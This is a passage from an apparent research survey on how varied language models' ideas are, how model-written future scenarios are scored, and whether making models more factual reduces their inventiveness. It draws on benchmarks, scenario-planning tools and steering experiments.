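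Newer models still produce a narrow range of work in at least one applied task, designing screens for apps and websites. *Design Creativity Bench* (Rusia, Bhole and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on 80 design tasks. Each task had two briefs with the same goal but a different product and content, such as dashboards for two different businesses. The paper defines "creative range" as the average difference between the two designs for each task, on a scale from 0 to 1. The models scored 0.581 and human designers scored 0.902. Even when a model designed screens for two unrelated tasks, the difference was 0.811, which is less than the difference between human designs for the same task.

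The narrowness was not a result of poor work, since every model met more than 90% of the criteria in its briefs. The best met 99.2%, compared with 98.0% for the designers. The designers had access to public galleries of other people's designs, which may have widened their range. Rusia and colleagues work at Kombai, a company that runs one of those galleries.

Rusia and colleagues also measured originality, meaning how much each model's designs differed from those of other companies' models given the same brief. Originality turned out to be unrelated to creative range. GPT-6 Astra ranked first on originality and last on creative range, so it has an unusual style and applies it to nearly everything. It also has the highest overall score, because creative range counts for only a tenth of the part of that score that measures variety. A buyer who wants ten different designs would do better to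 look at the separate scores.

Qiu and colleagues found signs that answers from the same model are becoming more alike, while answers from different models are becoming less alike. They compared five families of open models released between 2024 and 2026 on 25 measures of meaning, wording, grammar, layout and style. Among the measures that changed significantly, similarity rose within models on 17 of 22 and fell between models on 14 of 21. Comparing embeddings alone would have missed much of this, because different models say similar things in different words.

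Larger models do not give more varied answers. NoveltyBench tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025. Llama 3.2 1B averaged 6.7 distinct answers out of ten, while Llama 3.3 70B averaged 2.5, GPT-4o 2.9 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.8. Sen and colleagues also found that entropy stayed level or fell as model size increased.

### Different routes to one goal

Breadth matters when the first version of a plan fails. If the officer's only backup for a ferry is another ferry, fog will stop both. *Beyond One Path* (Park, Baek et al., 2026) introduces MUTATE, a benchmark that tests whether models can find different kinds of solution. Its ten text-based scenarios are similar to escape rooms, in which the model moves between places, picks up objects and tries to use or combine them.

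In one scenario, the goal is to get rid of a beehive. The model can put on protective clothing and remove the nest, calm the bees with smoke from a newspaper, call an expert whose number is on a flyer, or lure the swarm to a tree in the garden. Each stage of each scenario has four routes, for a total of 56. The model gets four attempts at each scenario, and the program blocks any route the model has already used.

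The best of eight models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 30 of the 56 routes (54%), and GPT-5.4 found 27. People found 80% on average. When a route was blocked, models tended to try a different tool that worked on the same principle. They also often built the right tool but used it directly on the obvious target instead of at an intermediate step.

MUTATE also gives credit for failed attempts, because four planned routes cannot include every good idea. Spraying the hive, for example, may fail and still be a sensible attempt at a new approach. An LLM judge marks each failed attempt for how far it departs from the object's normal use, how well the model has worked out the mechanism, and whether its reasoning justifies the action. These marks measure something different from the route count, since the models with the highest marks for mechanism and for justification were not the ones that found the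 most routes.

Park and colleagues then changed how the models generated ideas. After repeated failures on one object, the model sees only the scene and its tools, without the goal or the record of failures, and lists a few possible actions. It then gets the goal and the record back and chooses one of the actions. This raised GPT-5.4 from 27 routes to 38 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 30 to 41. GPT-5.4 found 33 routes with a version that kept the record of failures but skipped the separate listing step, so about half of its gain came from listing ideas before judging them. The test covers only ten scenarios and the models are not the newest, but all four models tested improved.

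### Asking for several answers and assigning personas

The most reliable way to get more breadth from a model is to let it see what it has already said. Zhang and colleagues compared four methods on 100 prompts with GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 2.0 Pro:

- repeating the prompt in fresh sessions
- rewording the prompt each time
- instructing the model to give every user a novel answer
- asking for a different answer in the same conversation, with the earlier answers still visible

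Rewording and the instruction increased breadth only slightly. Asking again in the same conversation raised the breadth of all three models' ideas to roughly that of eight people. Those eight were the researchers themselves, who work at the same institution, so a more mixed group would probably have produced a broader set of ideas.

Asking for several answers at once probably has a similar effect. In Schaeffer and colleagues' metaphors about time, models compared time to 37 things, 26 of which appeared only in replies that offered several metaphors. But five of the 15 models wrote most of those replies, so some of the variety may come from those models rather than the format.

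Neither method helps when different users each ask once. An instruction to be creative applies to all of them but has a modest effect. Wenger and Kenett told their seven models to be as "novel, original, and bold as possible" and promised $200 for the highest score. The average distance between the models' lists rose from 0.459 to 0.576, still well short of 0.738 for humans. Telling the models to be bland and unoriginal also raised it, to 0.492, which suggests that some of the effect comes simply from changing the prompt. *IDEAFix* (2026) similarly reports that prompting strategies made individual ideas more novel, but that the models' solutions stayed close together and leaned strongly towards digital technology.

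A persona is a short description of the person the model should answer as, such as a retired ferry captain. Its effect depends on whether every session gets the same persona or a different one. Schaeffer and colleagues gave 15 models the same persona, a poet known for startling imagery, and asked for metaphors on 12 topics. The embeddings of the answers spread out in many more directions, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a difference that could be due to chance. The share of answers that the labelling model could not assign to any idea roughly doubled, from 20% to between 39% and 45% under the strongest rewordings. Much of the extra spread may therefore come from different wording rather than different ideas.

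*Breaking Homogeneity* describes a way to choose a diverse set of personas. A program picks the personas least like the rest from a pool, a language model rewrites them to be more unusual, and the program discards near-duplicates. It then selects the final set so that the two most similar personas are as far apart as possible. On the Alternative Uses Test, Gemma-4-31B's answers were 78.8% more diverse with these personas than with the task alone, and 98.5% of them were valid. Sets of personas that were further apart generally produced more diverse answers, so a large set of similar personas would add little.

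### When more breadth is only noise

Like the Divergent Association Task, measures of spread give high scores to random words. Ten unrelated words in reply to the bridge question would form ten groups and have an effective number of 10. A measure of breadth therefore needs a separate check that each answer fits the task. Sen and colleagues use a panel of LLM judges to assess, for instance, whether a solution is safe and feasible.

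Accounting for quality can reverse a ranking. Llama 3.2 1B produced the most distinct answers in NoveltyBench, 6.7 out of ten, but scored only 2.8 out of 10 once quality counted as well. GPT-4o produced fewer than half as many distinct answers but scored 3.3. Gemma 2 2B produced 5.7 distinct answers and had the best combined score, 4.6, so a small model's breadth is not always just a result of its mistakes.

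Sometimes the user does not want breadth. When Zhang and colleagues asked for the best car to buy in 2023, eight people named eight different cars, while GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five replies printed in the paper. Any one of those people would probably name the same car if asked again, and a buyer who asks the model twice may prefer to hear the same advice. The drawback appears only across many buyers, who all hear about the same car.

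## Scoring scenarios of the future

A scenario describes how the present could develop into one possible future, which need not be the most likely one. Planners write scenarios in small sets to help an organisation prepare for several futures at once, and a set of scenarios that are too similar does not serve that purpose.

The oil company Shell made scenario planning famous in the early 1970s. According to *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026), a paper on automating the method, Shell's planners wrote scenarios ranging from one in which oil-producing countries restricted supply to one in which no crisis came and growth continued. When the 1973 embargo began, Shell's managers had already worked through a disruption on paper.

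This doesn't show that the planners could predict the embargo, because the same family of scenarios would also have covered a future without one. Shell's advantage was that its managers had already thought about a future they did not expect. That benefit is hard to score, and Abdelwahed and colleagues say the evidence is mixed on whether scenario planning corrects planners' biases.

### Five criteria and who can apply them

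Planners commonly judge each scenario by four criteria and the whole set by a fifth. The definitions below follow Abdelwahed and colleagues. The last column lists who could do the scoring.

| Criterion | Requirement | Possible scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | It can happen, even if it is unlikely | People who know the field, step by step |
| Internally consistent | Its parts can be true together | A careful reader, an LLM judge or a program with explicit rules |
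| Relevant | It bears on the decision at hand | The people who have to decide |
| Challenging | It departs from what the organisation expects | Anyone, if the organisation wrote its expectation down first |
| Differentiated (whole set) | The scenarios differ in structure and are not variations on one case | A program that compares endings, or people who sort the scenarios |

Suppose the town that closes its only bridge expects the ferry to run smoothly. A scenario in which ice stops the ferry in January is plausible if the river can freeze, but inconsistent if the ferry also runs on schedule that month. A scenario about museum ticket prices is irrelevant, and one in which the ferry runs smoothly is not challenging. If the ferry stops for a week in all four scenarios of a set, and only the cause differs (ice, fog, a storm or a flood), the set is barely differentiated because the town needs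 the same backup in each.

Plausibility causes the most scoring problems. Whether a scenario could happen is a yes-or-no question, but researchers usually ask raters to score it from 1 to 5. A rater who gives a 2 may mean only that the scenario is unlikely, which is not a flaw.

Consistency is easier to formalise. Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, use a method called cross-impact balance. Experts list the factors that matter and give each one a few possible states. They then score, from −3 to +3, how strongly each state of one factor supports or hinders each state of another. For a given scenario, the total support for state *l* of factor *j* is

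*θ*(*j*, *l*) = Σ *C*(state of factor *i*, state *l* of factor *j*), summed over all other factors *i*

where *C* is the experts' score. The scenario is consistent if every factor is in the state with the highest total, ties allowed.

Suppose a scenario has a closed canal, weak demand for goods and normal freight rates. If a closed canal scores +2 for high rates and −2 for normal ones, while weak demand scores −1 for high rates and +1 for normal ones, then high rates total +1 and normal rates −1. The scenario fails the test because it has normal rates, which score lower than high ones.

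Ross and Ross had one language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, play a panel of five experts on Germany's energy transition. The panel chose 15 factors with three states each, which allow about 14 million combinations, and supplied all the scores. Ross and Ross warn that a scenario can pass the test without being a coherent story. The test also checks scenarios only against the table of scores, so if the table contains a mistake about freight markets, a scenario with the same mistake will pass.

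### How people have rated model-written scenarios

Foresight professionals already use AI to develop scenarios. *AI in Strategic Foresight* (World Economic Forum, 2025) reports a survey of 167 foresight experts from 55 countries, which the forum and the OECD ran in mid-2025. Two-thirds used AI in their work, and 63% of those users applied it to scenario development, or about four in ten of all respondents. The most commonly reported benefit was saving time (39%), well ahead of new ideas (12%). The respondents came from three organisations' networks, so the figures may not hold for the whole profession.

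*Instant Scenarios*, by two OECD staff members, describes a series of seven prompts for developing scenarios with a language model. The user describes an organisation and its surroundings, the model lists changes that could disrupt the organisation's plans, and the fifth prompt asks for four contrasting and coherent stories. They recommend using the results for informal internal discussion, but not in official publications without thorough review. They also hold that scenarios are valuable only through the learning and decisions they lead to. By that standard, the best way to score scenarios would be to follow those decisions, but researchers have mostly asked readers for their opinions instead.

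The trials of a GPT-4 tool called the Time Machine came a little closer. In six workshops, 222 people in 38 groups, many of them health professionals, proposed hypotheses about the future and picked up to four trends from a deck of 80 cards. GPT-4 turned each combination into a written scenario, 198 in all. The participants then answered two yes-or-no questions. Depending on the workshop, 47% to 94% said the scenario had generated debate, and 50% to 100% said it had contributed new ideas.

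The 100% came from the smallest batch, 11 scenarios in which clinical staff explored the effects of measures they had proposed themselves, so some of the new ideas probably came from the staff. Between workshops, the organisers also changed the prompt and the way groups formed hypotheses. They had no human-written scenarios for comparison. Participants noticed a bias towards technological optimism, which a yes-or-no question about new ideas would not reveal.

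*Investigating the Perception of the Future in GPT-3, -3.5 and GPT-4* (Kozachek, 2023) compares scenarios written by humans and by models. Kozachek collected 1,080 scenarios from public reports on Europe's future, each condensed to about a sentence, and had the three models write as many in the same style. In an online survey, 42 experts judged whether scenarios in a random sample were written by a human or a machine. The models' scenarios scored between 18.25 and 19.25 for "human-made", while the human ones scored 11.17.

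Kozachek concluded that the experts could not tell the two apart. However, the scores suggest that they noticed a difference and misread it, since people who were only guessing would have treated both kinds alike. This may be because condensing long reports had made the human sentences stilted.

More importantly, the five criteria do not include passing for human. Asked about European ecology in 2030, 2040 and 2050, GPT-4 gave nearly the same sentence about hydrogen energy three times, and GPT-3.5 repeated its sentence word for word. Experts who saw one sentence at a time had little chance of noticing the repetition. These models are long out of date, but this flaw in the method would also affect a test of current models.

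The largest collection, with 8,356 short scenarios, comes from *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues, 2026). The paper used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, to write up to five risks of using AI agents for each of 2,078 job tasks, such as diagnosing acute conditions in a hospital. Forty-five workers in ten occupations each rated ten scenarios about their own job, and an LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash, rated all 8,356.

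| Quality (1 to 5) | Workers | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | 4.03 | 4.81 |
| Connection to the task | 3.94 | 4.60 |
| Usefulness | 3.70 | 3.38 |
| Originality | 2.96 | 1.80 |
| Rarity | 3.00 | 1.28 |

La Malfa and colleagues suggest that the judge recognised patterns from its training data, while the workers met many of the ideas for the first time. If so, the workers' ratings show whether a risk is new to people in their occupation, and the judge's are closer to showing whether anyone has written about it before. An employer who wants to warn staff needs the workers' ratings, but a researcher looking for unknown risks needs the judge's.

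The comparison is limited because the workers saw only about 100 different scenarios and nobody rated human-written ones. La Malfa and colleagues also checked the judge against a second model on 370 scenarios. The two models' plausibility marks fell in the same broad band (positive, neutral or negative) 98.9% of the time, but this agreement was easy to reach because nearly every scenario got a high mark.

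Ratings of single scenarios also don't measure how varied the collection is. La Malfa and colleagues sorted the scenarios into 15 categories, and 52% fell into two of them, mistaken actions by the agent and the loss of workers' skills. None fell under geopolitical and security risks, a category the team had created only because real incidents belonged there. The prompt asked about everyday job tasks, which may explain why that category was empty.

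### Polyscene and an explicit definition of breadth

In Polyscene (October 2026), the analyst decides what counts as a different future before the program writes any scenarios. Polyscene is a planner rather than a language model, and it searches through chains of events that a formal model allows. Abdelwahed and colleagues illustrate it with a simplified version of Shell's situation in 1972.

1. The analyst lists the facts that can change and the events that change them. In the Shell example, war can break out between Israel and Egypt, the United States can resupply Israel, the oil cartel can impose an embargo, the cartel can split, and the importing economy can grow. Each event has conditions. The embargo, for instance, requires that the United States has already resupplied Israel.
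2. The analyst names the drivers, which are the facts whose final values distinguish one future from another. Here they are whether the cartel is united and whether the region is at war. The analyst also states the organisation's concern (the importer's ability to buy oil) and the future it expects (a united cartel and peace).
3. The analyst describes the starting situation and sets a budget, the largest number of events a scenario may contain.
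4. The program searches every chain of events within the budget, rejects those that break a criterion, and returns one chain for each remaining combination of driver values.

Each criterion becomes a rule. In a consistent scenario, a divided cartel cannot impose an embargo. In a relevant one, the importer's ability to buy oil must be different at the end than at the start, and in a challenging one, the drivers must end somewhere other than the expected future. For a scenario to be plausible, a country's action must serve its own aims, respond to another country or prepare for an action that does, and a war or a split must lead to some later action.

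With at most three events, the model allows 14 chains, counting the empty one. Ten of them contain a war or a split that leads to nothing, and two more leave the importer's ability to buy oil unchanged. The remaining two are a war followed by resupply and then an embargo, and a cartel split followed by growth. Allowing a fourth event adds a third future, in which the cartel is divided and the region is at war.

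Breadth here is the number of driver combinations that the set reaches. Unlike embedding distance, it doesn't increase just because two stories use different words, and two chains that reach the same ending in a different order count once. The drawback is that the analyst's choice of drivers determines in advance which futures count as different. If the driver is "canal closed", a closure by drought and a closure by war count as the same future, although a shipping company would prepare for them differently. The program also can't produce an event that the analyst left out of the model. A language model isn't limited to a fixed list of events, but its scenarios aren't guaranteed to be consistent or different from one another.

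### What a hit is worth in a look-back test

Abdelwahed and colleagues tested whether such sets contain what later happens by starting their model from 1 January 2021. They modelled 65 kinds of event among China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States, and took the starting relations largely from a database of news reports. The drivers were whether each of the 15 country pairs was at war, which gives 32,768 possible combinations. With a limit of five events, the program returned eight of them.

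| Wars at the end of the scenario | Fought by 1 January 2026? |
|---|---|
| Russia–Ukraine | yes |
| Iran–Israel | yes |
| Iran–United States | yes |
| Iran–Israel and Iran–United States | both |
| Iran–Ukraine and Iran–United States | only Iran–United States |
| Iran–United States and Russia–United States | only Iran–United States |
| Iran–Ukraine | no |
| Russia–United States | no |

The set warns of war between five of the 15 pairs, meaning that each of the five goes to war in at least one scenario. Three of those warnings came true, and none of the other ten pairs fought, so the set covered all three wars that happened. Both figures matter, because a set that put all 15 pairs at war would also cover all three wars, but only three of its 15 warnings would come true.

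Five pairs picked at random from the 15 would include all three wars only 2.2% of the time, so chance is a poor explanation for this result. However, the planner's starting data already listed seven pairs as hostile or tense in January 2021 and the other eight as neutral. Five pairs picked at random from those seven would include all three wars 29% of the time. Much of the success therefore comes from knowing which countries were on bad terms, which any newspaper reader would have known.

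The number of hits also depends on what qualifies as a war. Abdelwahed and colleagues include any exchange in which each side strikes the other's forces or territory, so the fighting between Iran and the United States from 22 to 24 June 2025 is a hit. A stricter definition could leave two hits out of five. The three wars overlapped in time, but no scenario contained all three, and Russia–Ukraine and Iran–United States appeared together only at a budget of seven.

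A set of scenarios can also get the outcome right but the events leading to it wrong. In a second test, on shipping, the program's scenarios correctly included ships diverting from the Panama Canal, but they blamed a blockage and sent the ships around the tip of South America. In reality, drought restricted the canal from 2023, and the shipping company Maersk moved some of its cargo across Panama by rail. A company that had prepared for the blockage would have been looking for the wrong warning signs, so the outcome and the events leading to it need separate marks.

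The shipping test covered four routes with three endings each. Three of the 11 endings that the team had not used to tune the model came true. The Suez Canal endings included the diversion of ships from the Red Sea that began in December 2023. They did not include the consequence that mattered most to manufacturers, which was that Tesla, Volvo Cars and others stopped European plants in January 2024 for lack of parts. In the model, a plant stoppage requires more than five events.

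Hindsight can affect such a test in several ways. The team left out one ending, the blockage of the Suez Canal by the container ship *Ever Given* in March 2021, which they had used to decide how far traffic must fall before a route counts as closed. They disclosed this, but other choices are harder to correct for. They picked the countries and routes in 2026, knowing which had made news. The list includes Baltimore, where a ship brought down a bridge and closed the port in 2024. They also wrote the rules for every event after the fact. To limit the problem, they took the kinds of event from publications older than 2021 and tuned the conflict model on weeks in 2020. These steps make deliberate fitting unlikely, but they can't remove the influence of what the modellers already knew.

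The problem is worse for language models, because a model trained on text about 2022 can't imagine the future as it looked from 2021. A fair look-back test has to start after the model's training data ends. The cleanest design is to publish a set of scenarios now, along with the rules for scoring them, and score them once the period they cover has passed.

### Checking imagined consequences in a game

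Waiting to see what happens shows only the results of the choices people made. Scenarios often concern what would follow from a different choice, and in most subjects nobody can find that out. Board games are an exception, because software programmed with the rules can calculate the result of any move.

*From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on the game Diplomacy, in which seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe. Players write their orders in secret, and all the orders take effect at once. The team took positions from recorded games, replaced one player's orders with different ones, and asked language models to predict the next board. They compared each prediction with the result computed by the rules software.

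Each model took the test twice, once with the other six players' recorded orders and once without them. The score is F1, which combines the share of predicted changes that are right with the share of real changes that the model predicted. Qwen3-8B, a small model trained on thousands of game positions, scored 77.3% with the other players' orders and 44.3% without them. When the new orders made no difference to the board, Qwen3-8B still predicted a difference in 29.4% of cases with the other players' orders and 59.6% without them. GPT-6-Sol, which had no training on the game records, scored about 57% either way.

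Part of Qwen3-8B's drop is unavoidable, since even a perfect player could not know six sets of secret orders. But the models' predictions were also too optimistic. When an agent planned a game inside a model that lacked the other players' orders, its plans usually succeeded more often there than in the real game. Scenario writers can make the same mistake if they work out the effects of an action and forget that rivals, customers and governments will react.

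A game engine can check whether a consequence follows from the rules, but not whether the scenario is original, relevant or worth preparing for. Few real subjects have such an engine. Ni and colleagues' other test used trades on Polymarket, where they could not verify the effect of a trade that nobody made. For most scenarios, the nearest substitute is to calculate the steps that can be calculated, such as how long a detour takes and when a factory runs out of parts.

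### A worked scoring sheet

Suppose a European factory gets its parts by ship from Asia through a canal. It keeps ten days of parts in stock, and the detour around Africa takes 14 days longer. The managers expect the canal to stay open, the ships to keep using it and the factory to keep running. Two models each write four scenarios for them.

Each column below needs a different scorer. A researcher looks up five factual statements per scenario, such as the number of ships that use the canal each day. An engineer checks whether the parts of the story fit together. Shipping experts rate plausibility from 1 to 5. The last column shows how many of the three expectations fail.

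| Scenario | Facts right | Consistent | Plausibility | Distance from the expected future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1: a ship runs aground and closes the canal for six days | 5/5 | yes | 4.8 | 1/3 |
| A2: high winds close the canal for four days | 5/5 | yes | 4.9 | 1/3 |
| A3: a pilots' strike closes the canal for five days | 5/5 | yes | 4.7 | 1/3 |
| A4: a burning ship closes the canal for seven days | 5/5 | yes | 4.8 | 1/3 |
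| B1: a bridge falls into the canal and closes it for eight days | 4/5 | yes | 3.8 | 1/3 |
| B2: attacks send ships round Africa for a year, and the factory keeps running | 3/5 | no | 3.0 | 1/3 |
| B3: insurers stop covering the canal, ships go round Africa, and the factory stops for four days | 4/5 | yes | 2.7 | 2/3 |
| B4: rivals book all the space on ships through the canal, the parts go round Africa, and the factory stops for four days | 3/5 | yes | 2.5 | 2/3 |

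B2 fails on consistency because ten days of stock can't cover a 14-day gap, and the story gives no other source of parts.

Differentiation is a property of the whole set, so it is not in that table. In this example, it is the number of different endings divided by the number of scenarios. All four scenarios in set A end the same way, with the canal closed for a few days and the factory running, so the set scores 1/4. Set B has three different endings, because B3 and B4 end alike, so it scores 3/4. To compare the sets, the managers convert each column to a scale from 0 to 1. For plausibility, they subtract 1 from the mark and divide by 4.

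| Set | Facts | Consistency | Plausibility | Distance | Differentiation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| B, corrected | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Set A ranks first by average but is worse for these managers. It shows four times that a short closure will do no harm, which their ten days of stock already ensure. Set B shows that a detour would outlast their stock.

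Set B's errors are also easy to fix. Someone can correct the six false statements in an afternoon and repair B2 by having the factory fly in parts for four days. Set B then overtakes set A without any new ideas. Set A has no errors to fix, so it can improve only if someone thinks of different futures.

Changing the weights would reverse the order here, but with enough weight on distance and differentiation, four absurd scenarios with different endings could score highest. Totals also hide differences between individual scenarios. The UNSW Business School's *Tomorrow's decisions need yesterday's wisdom and today's AI* describes a framework for deciding how to respond to scenarios. Managers rate each one from 1 to 5 on probability, effect on current business, urgency and disruption to strategy, then add up the ratings. A remote catastrophe rated 1, 5, 1 and 5 gets the same total, 12, as a moderate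 problem rated 3 on all four. The managers might want insurance against the first and a routine plan for the second.

A better procedure uses the columns one at a time. The managers correct the facts and the contradictions, drop any scenario that can't happen, and compare the sets on what is left. The wording of the plausibility question affects which scenarios they drop. If they drop every scenario that the experts rated below 3, they lose B3 and B4, the only two in which the factory stops. If they ask the experts only whether each scenario can happen, both will probably stay in, because real factories stopped in much this way in January 2024.

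## Whether factual accuracy and divergent thinking trade off

In the factory example, the more varied set of scenarios also contained more false statements. A developer can improve both accuracy and inventiveness if the two are largely separate in a language model, but not if improving one always reduces the other. To test this, researchers have made models more factual and measured their inventiveness, and made models more inventive and measured their accuracy.

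### False claims and untestable ideas

Suppose a model tells the council officer three new things about closing the bridge:

1. The ferry can take 180 people an hour, so 400 schoolchildren would need more than two hours to cross.
2. The queue at the landing could be a good place for market stalls.
3. When a nearby town closed its bridge, the bakeries by the ferry doubled their sales.

*Deep Research* (2025), a survey of AI systems that search for sources and write reports, would call the conclusion about the schoolchildren "deductive novelty" because it follows from known facts. It would call the market stalls "generative novelty", meaning a new combination or perspective. The bakery claim looks like a finding, but the model made it up.

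An LLM judge that scores only originality may rate all three alike. The researchers therefore suggest pairing novelty scores with validity checks, such as linking each claim to a source and removing sources one at a time to see which ones a conclusion needs. In these examples, the conclusion about the schoolchildren depends on the ferry's capacity, while the bakery claim has no source.

Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Heaven-Sent or Hell-Bent?*, sort hallucinations into "intelligent" and "defective" and regard the intelligent ones as a catalyst for creativity. The bakery claim might count as intelligent if it led the officer to offer stalls by the landing. But the model could have suggested the stalls without inventing any sales figures, so it should get credit for the idea, not the false claim.

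Graders also need to exclude conjectures from the count of false statements. Otherwise, inventive models will appear to hallucinate more, whether or not inventiveness makes them less accurate.

### Three methods for reducing false statements

Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025), in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, measured how three existing methods for making models more factual affect performance on creative tasks.

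- **Chain of Verification (CoVe):** The model drafts an answer, writes questions that check the draft, answers them and then writes a final version.
- **Decoding by Contrasting Layers (DoLa):** A model processes text through a stack of layers, and a program can work out next-token scores from any of them. DoLa subtracts an earlier layer's scores from the last layer's, which favours tokens that gain support late in the stack.
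- **Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG):** A program finds related documents and adds them to the prompt.

The first task, NeoCoder, has 199 competition programming problems, with bans on up to five programming techniques. Five models with 1 to 70 billion parameters attempted it. In the second, CS4, a model revises a story to meet between 7 and 39 requirements. Three models with up to 8 billion parameters attempted CS4, without RAG because there was no obvious set of documents to search.

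"Divergent" meant something different in each task. In NeoCoder, it is the share of techniques in a model's program that appear in none of the roughly 30 human solutions to the same problem. A program that uses sorting, a loop, a dictionary and a bitmask scores 1/4 if only the bitmask is missing from the human solutions. The formula does not require the program to work, so a broken program can score well if it uses techniques absent from the human solutions.

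CS4 scores a story's divergence by taking the share of its two-word sequences that are distinct and multiplying it by the same shares for three-word and four-word sequences. "The ferry stops and the ferry starts" has six two-word sequences, of which five are distinct, and repeats no three-word or four-word sequence, so it scores 5/6, or 0.83. This score measures only wording, so a story with a worn-out plot can score high by never repeating a phrase, and random words would score close to 1. The programming score comes closer to measuring ideas, because a technique is a way of solving a problem.

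The table shows the change in divergent scores relative to the same model without the method.

| Method | Programming | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| CoVe | up to about +12.5% for Llama 1B, +2% to +4% for Llama 8B and Qwen-Coder 7B, −3% to +2% for Mistral 7B | +5% to +8% for the two Llama models, about +2% for Mistral 7B |
| DoLa | mostly −2.5% to −0.5%, with one result of about +3% | about −8% for Llama 1B, −3% to −2% for the others |
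| RAG | −5% to +3%, depending on the model | not tested |

These percentages are relative to the original score. If Llama 1B started at 0.20, a rise of 12.5% would take it to 0.225, or one more unusual technique in every 40. Most of the other changes are a few per cent, averaged over three runs, so the direction of CoVe's and DoLa's effects is better supported than their size. Scores for convergent thinking, which required correct programs or coherent stories that met the requirements, hardly changed.

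Banerjee and colleagues did not report how factual the models were with and without each method, and a program for a competition problem contains few factual claims. Their results show that methods developed for factuality also affect variety, but not how much variety models lose for a given gain in accuracy.

They suggest that CoVe's questions make a model explore alternatives, as questions do for people. But they did not isolate the cause, and simply telling the model to revise its draft might have had the same effect. For DoLa, they used linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a property of the output from a model's internal signals. Probes on early layers predicted divergent programs better than probes on later layers, and DoLa works by subtracting an earlier layer's scores.

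Amplifying the five layers most associated with divergent output and suppressing the five least associated raised divergent scores in Llama and Qwen-Coder without lowering convergent scores. The probes had to be trained on the same model's output, since probes trained on Llama's programs did not help with Qwen-Coder.

RAG's small effect may be due to unhelpful documents. The program searched coding tutorials and documentation, but the mathematics in the problems was embedded in brief stories. Better grounding may do more. In *Building Bridges of Thought*, Su, Tsao and Chiang guided models' associations with a knowledge graph, a network of things joined by stated relations. They report more creative output with no loss of factual accuracy in tests that included GPT-4o.

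### Switching off the parts that matter for stories

Glazer, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs*, looked for the internal parts that a model needs for creative writing and then tested how those parts affect its factual accuracy. They used two 2024 models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

The parts were attention heads, which move information between tokens, and quarters of the feed-forward blocks that process each token. The team switched off one part at a time while the model wrote stories, replacing the part's output with its average so that it no longer responded to the text. One set of stories had at most five sentences and had to include three given words. The team scored it on "surprise", the average semantic distance between consecutive sentences. The other set was CS4, with GPT-4 as judge. For each model, the team kept the ten parts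 that lowered creativity most across both sets when switched off.

They then switched those parts off one by one while the model answered 2,000 questions from each of two factual tests, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. For comparison, they did the same with 200 parts chosen at random. For several of the ten, this raised accuracy on both tests by much more than switching off the random parts did. When asked to name the slug-like alien gangster in *Star Wars*, Llama first answered "Greedo", but with one attention head switched off it answered "Jabba the Hutt".

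Two checks rule out simple explanations. The answers stayed about the same length, so brevity does not explain the gain. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, barely changed (from 6.40 to 6.41 for Llama and from 6.50 to 6.51 for Qwen), so the models still handled language normally. But Glazer and colleagues present only the parts that clearly beat the random ones, and a part can evidently matter for stories without harming factual accuracy.

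### Steering towards creativity

Their second experiment used activation steering. The team gave each model 50 sets of three words and asked for two stories from each set, one creative and one plain. They averaged the difference between the model's internal activations for the creative and plain stories to get a direction, then added multiples of it to make the model's writing more creative or subtracted them to make it less so.

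| Steering | Llama: TriviaQA accuracy | Llama: surprise | Qwen: TriviaQA accuracy | Qwen: surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 54.2% | 0.039 | 50.0% | 0.058 |
| −1.5 | 50.2% | 0.036 | 48.0% | 0.062 |
| 0 | 50.2% | 0.051 | 45.0% | 0.079 |
| +1.5 | 47.1% | 0.049 | 38.3% | 0.077 |
| +2 | 44.0% | 0.057 | 33.8% | 0.083 |

Over the whole range, accuracy falls as surprise rises in both models, but accuracy can also fall with little or no gain in surprise. With steering at +2, Qwen loses 11.2 points of accuracy, a quarter of what it had, and gains 5% in surprise. At +1.5, both models lose accuracy and are slightly less surprising than with no steering.

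The team built the direction using creative prompts that told the model to avoid the most obvious story, so "petrol, diesel, pump" must not lead to someone filling a car. The direction may therefore partly represent avoiding the obvious, which is useful in a story but not on a trivia question, where the obvious answer is usually right. If so, the experiment shows that applying this habit to trivia lowers accuracy, which is a narrower finding than a conflict between imagination and knowledge.

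The same steering also changed scores on the two standard tests of divergent thinking.

| Test | Model | Away from creativity | No steering | Towards creativity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative Uses | Llama | 16.24 | 19.29 | 28.57 |
| Alternative Uses | Qwen | 9.81 | 10.08 | 10.51 |
| Divergent Association | Llama | 70.60 | 74.65 | 74.36 |
| Divergent Association | Qwen | 65.45 | 68.10 | 73.67 |

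Steering away from creativity lowered all four scores. Steering towards it raised three of them, including Llama's Alternative Uses score, which rose by almost half. The team also built a direction from the difference between correct and incorrect trivia answers. Steering towards correct answers lowered Qwen's Divergent Association score from 68.10 to 60.68, but lowered the other three by less than one point each. The team checked perplexity when parts of the models were switched off but not when the models were steered, and random words score well on the Divergent Association Task, so some of the gains from steering could be noise.

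Glazer and colleagues call the trade-off a structural property of how these models represent and generate text. Their claim gets some support from Schapiro, Park and colleagues, whose weight adjustment raised word-association scores but lowered scores on a knowledge exam by about three points. But all of these models are small, with 14 billion parameters at most, and Glazer and colleagues leave open whether larger models work the same way. Their factual tests also used only short answers.

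### Training on correct answers alone

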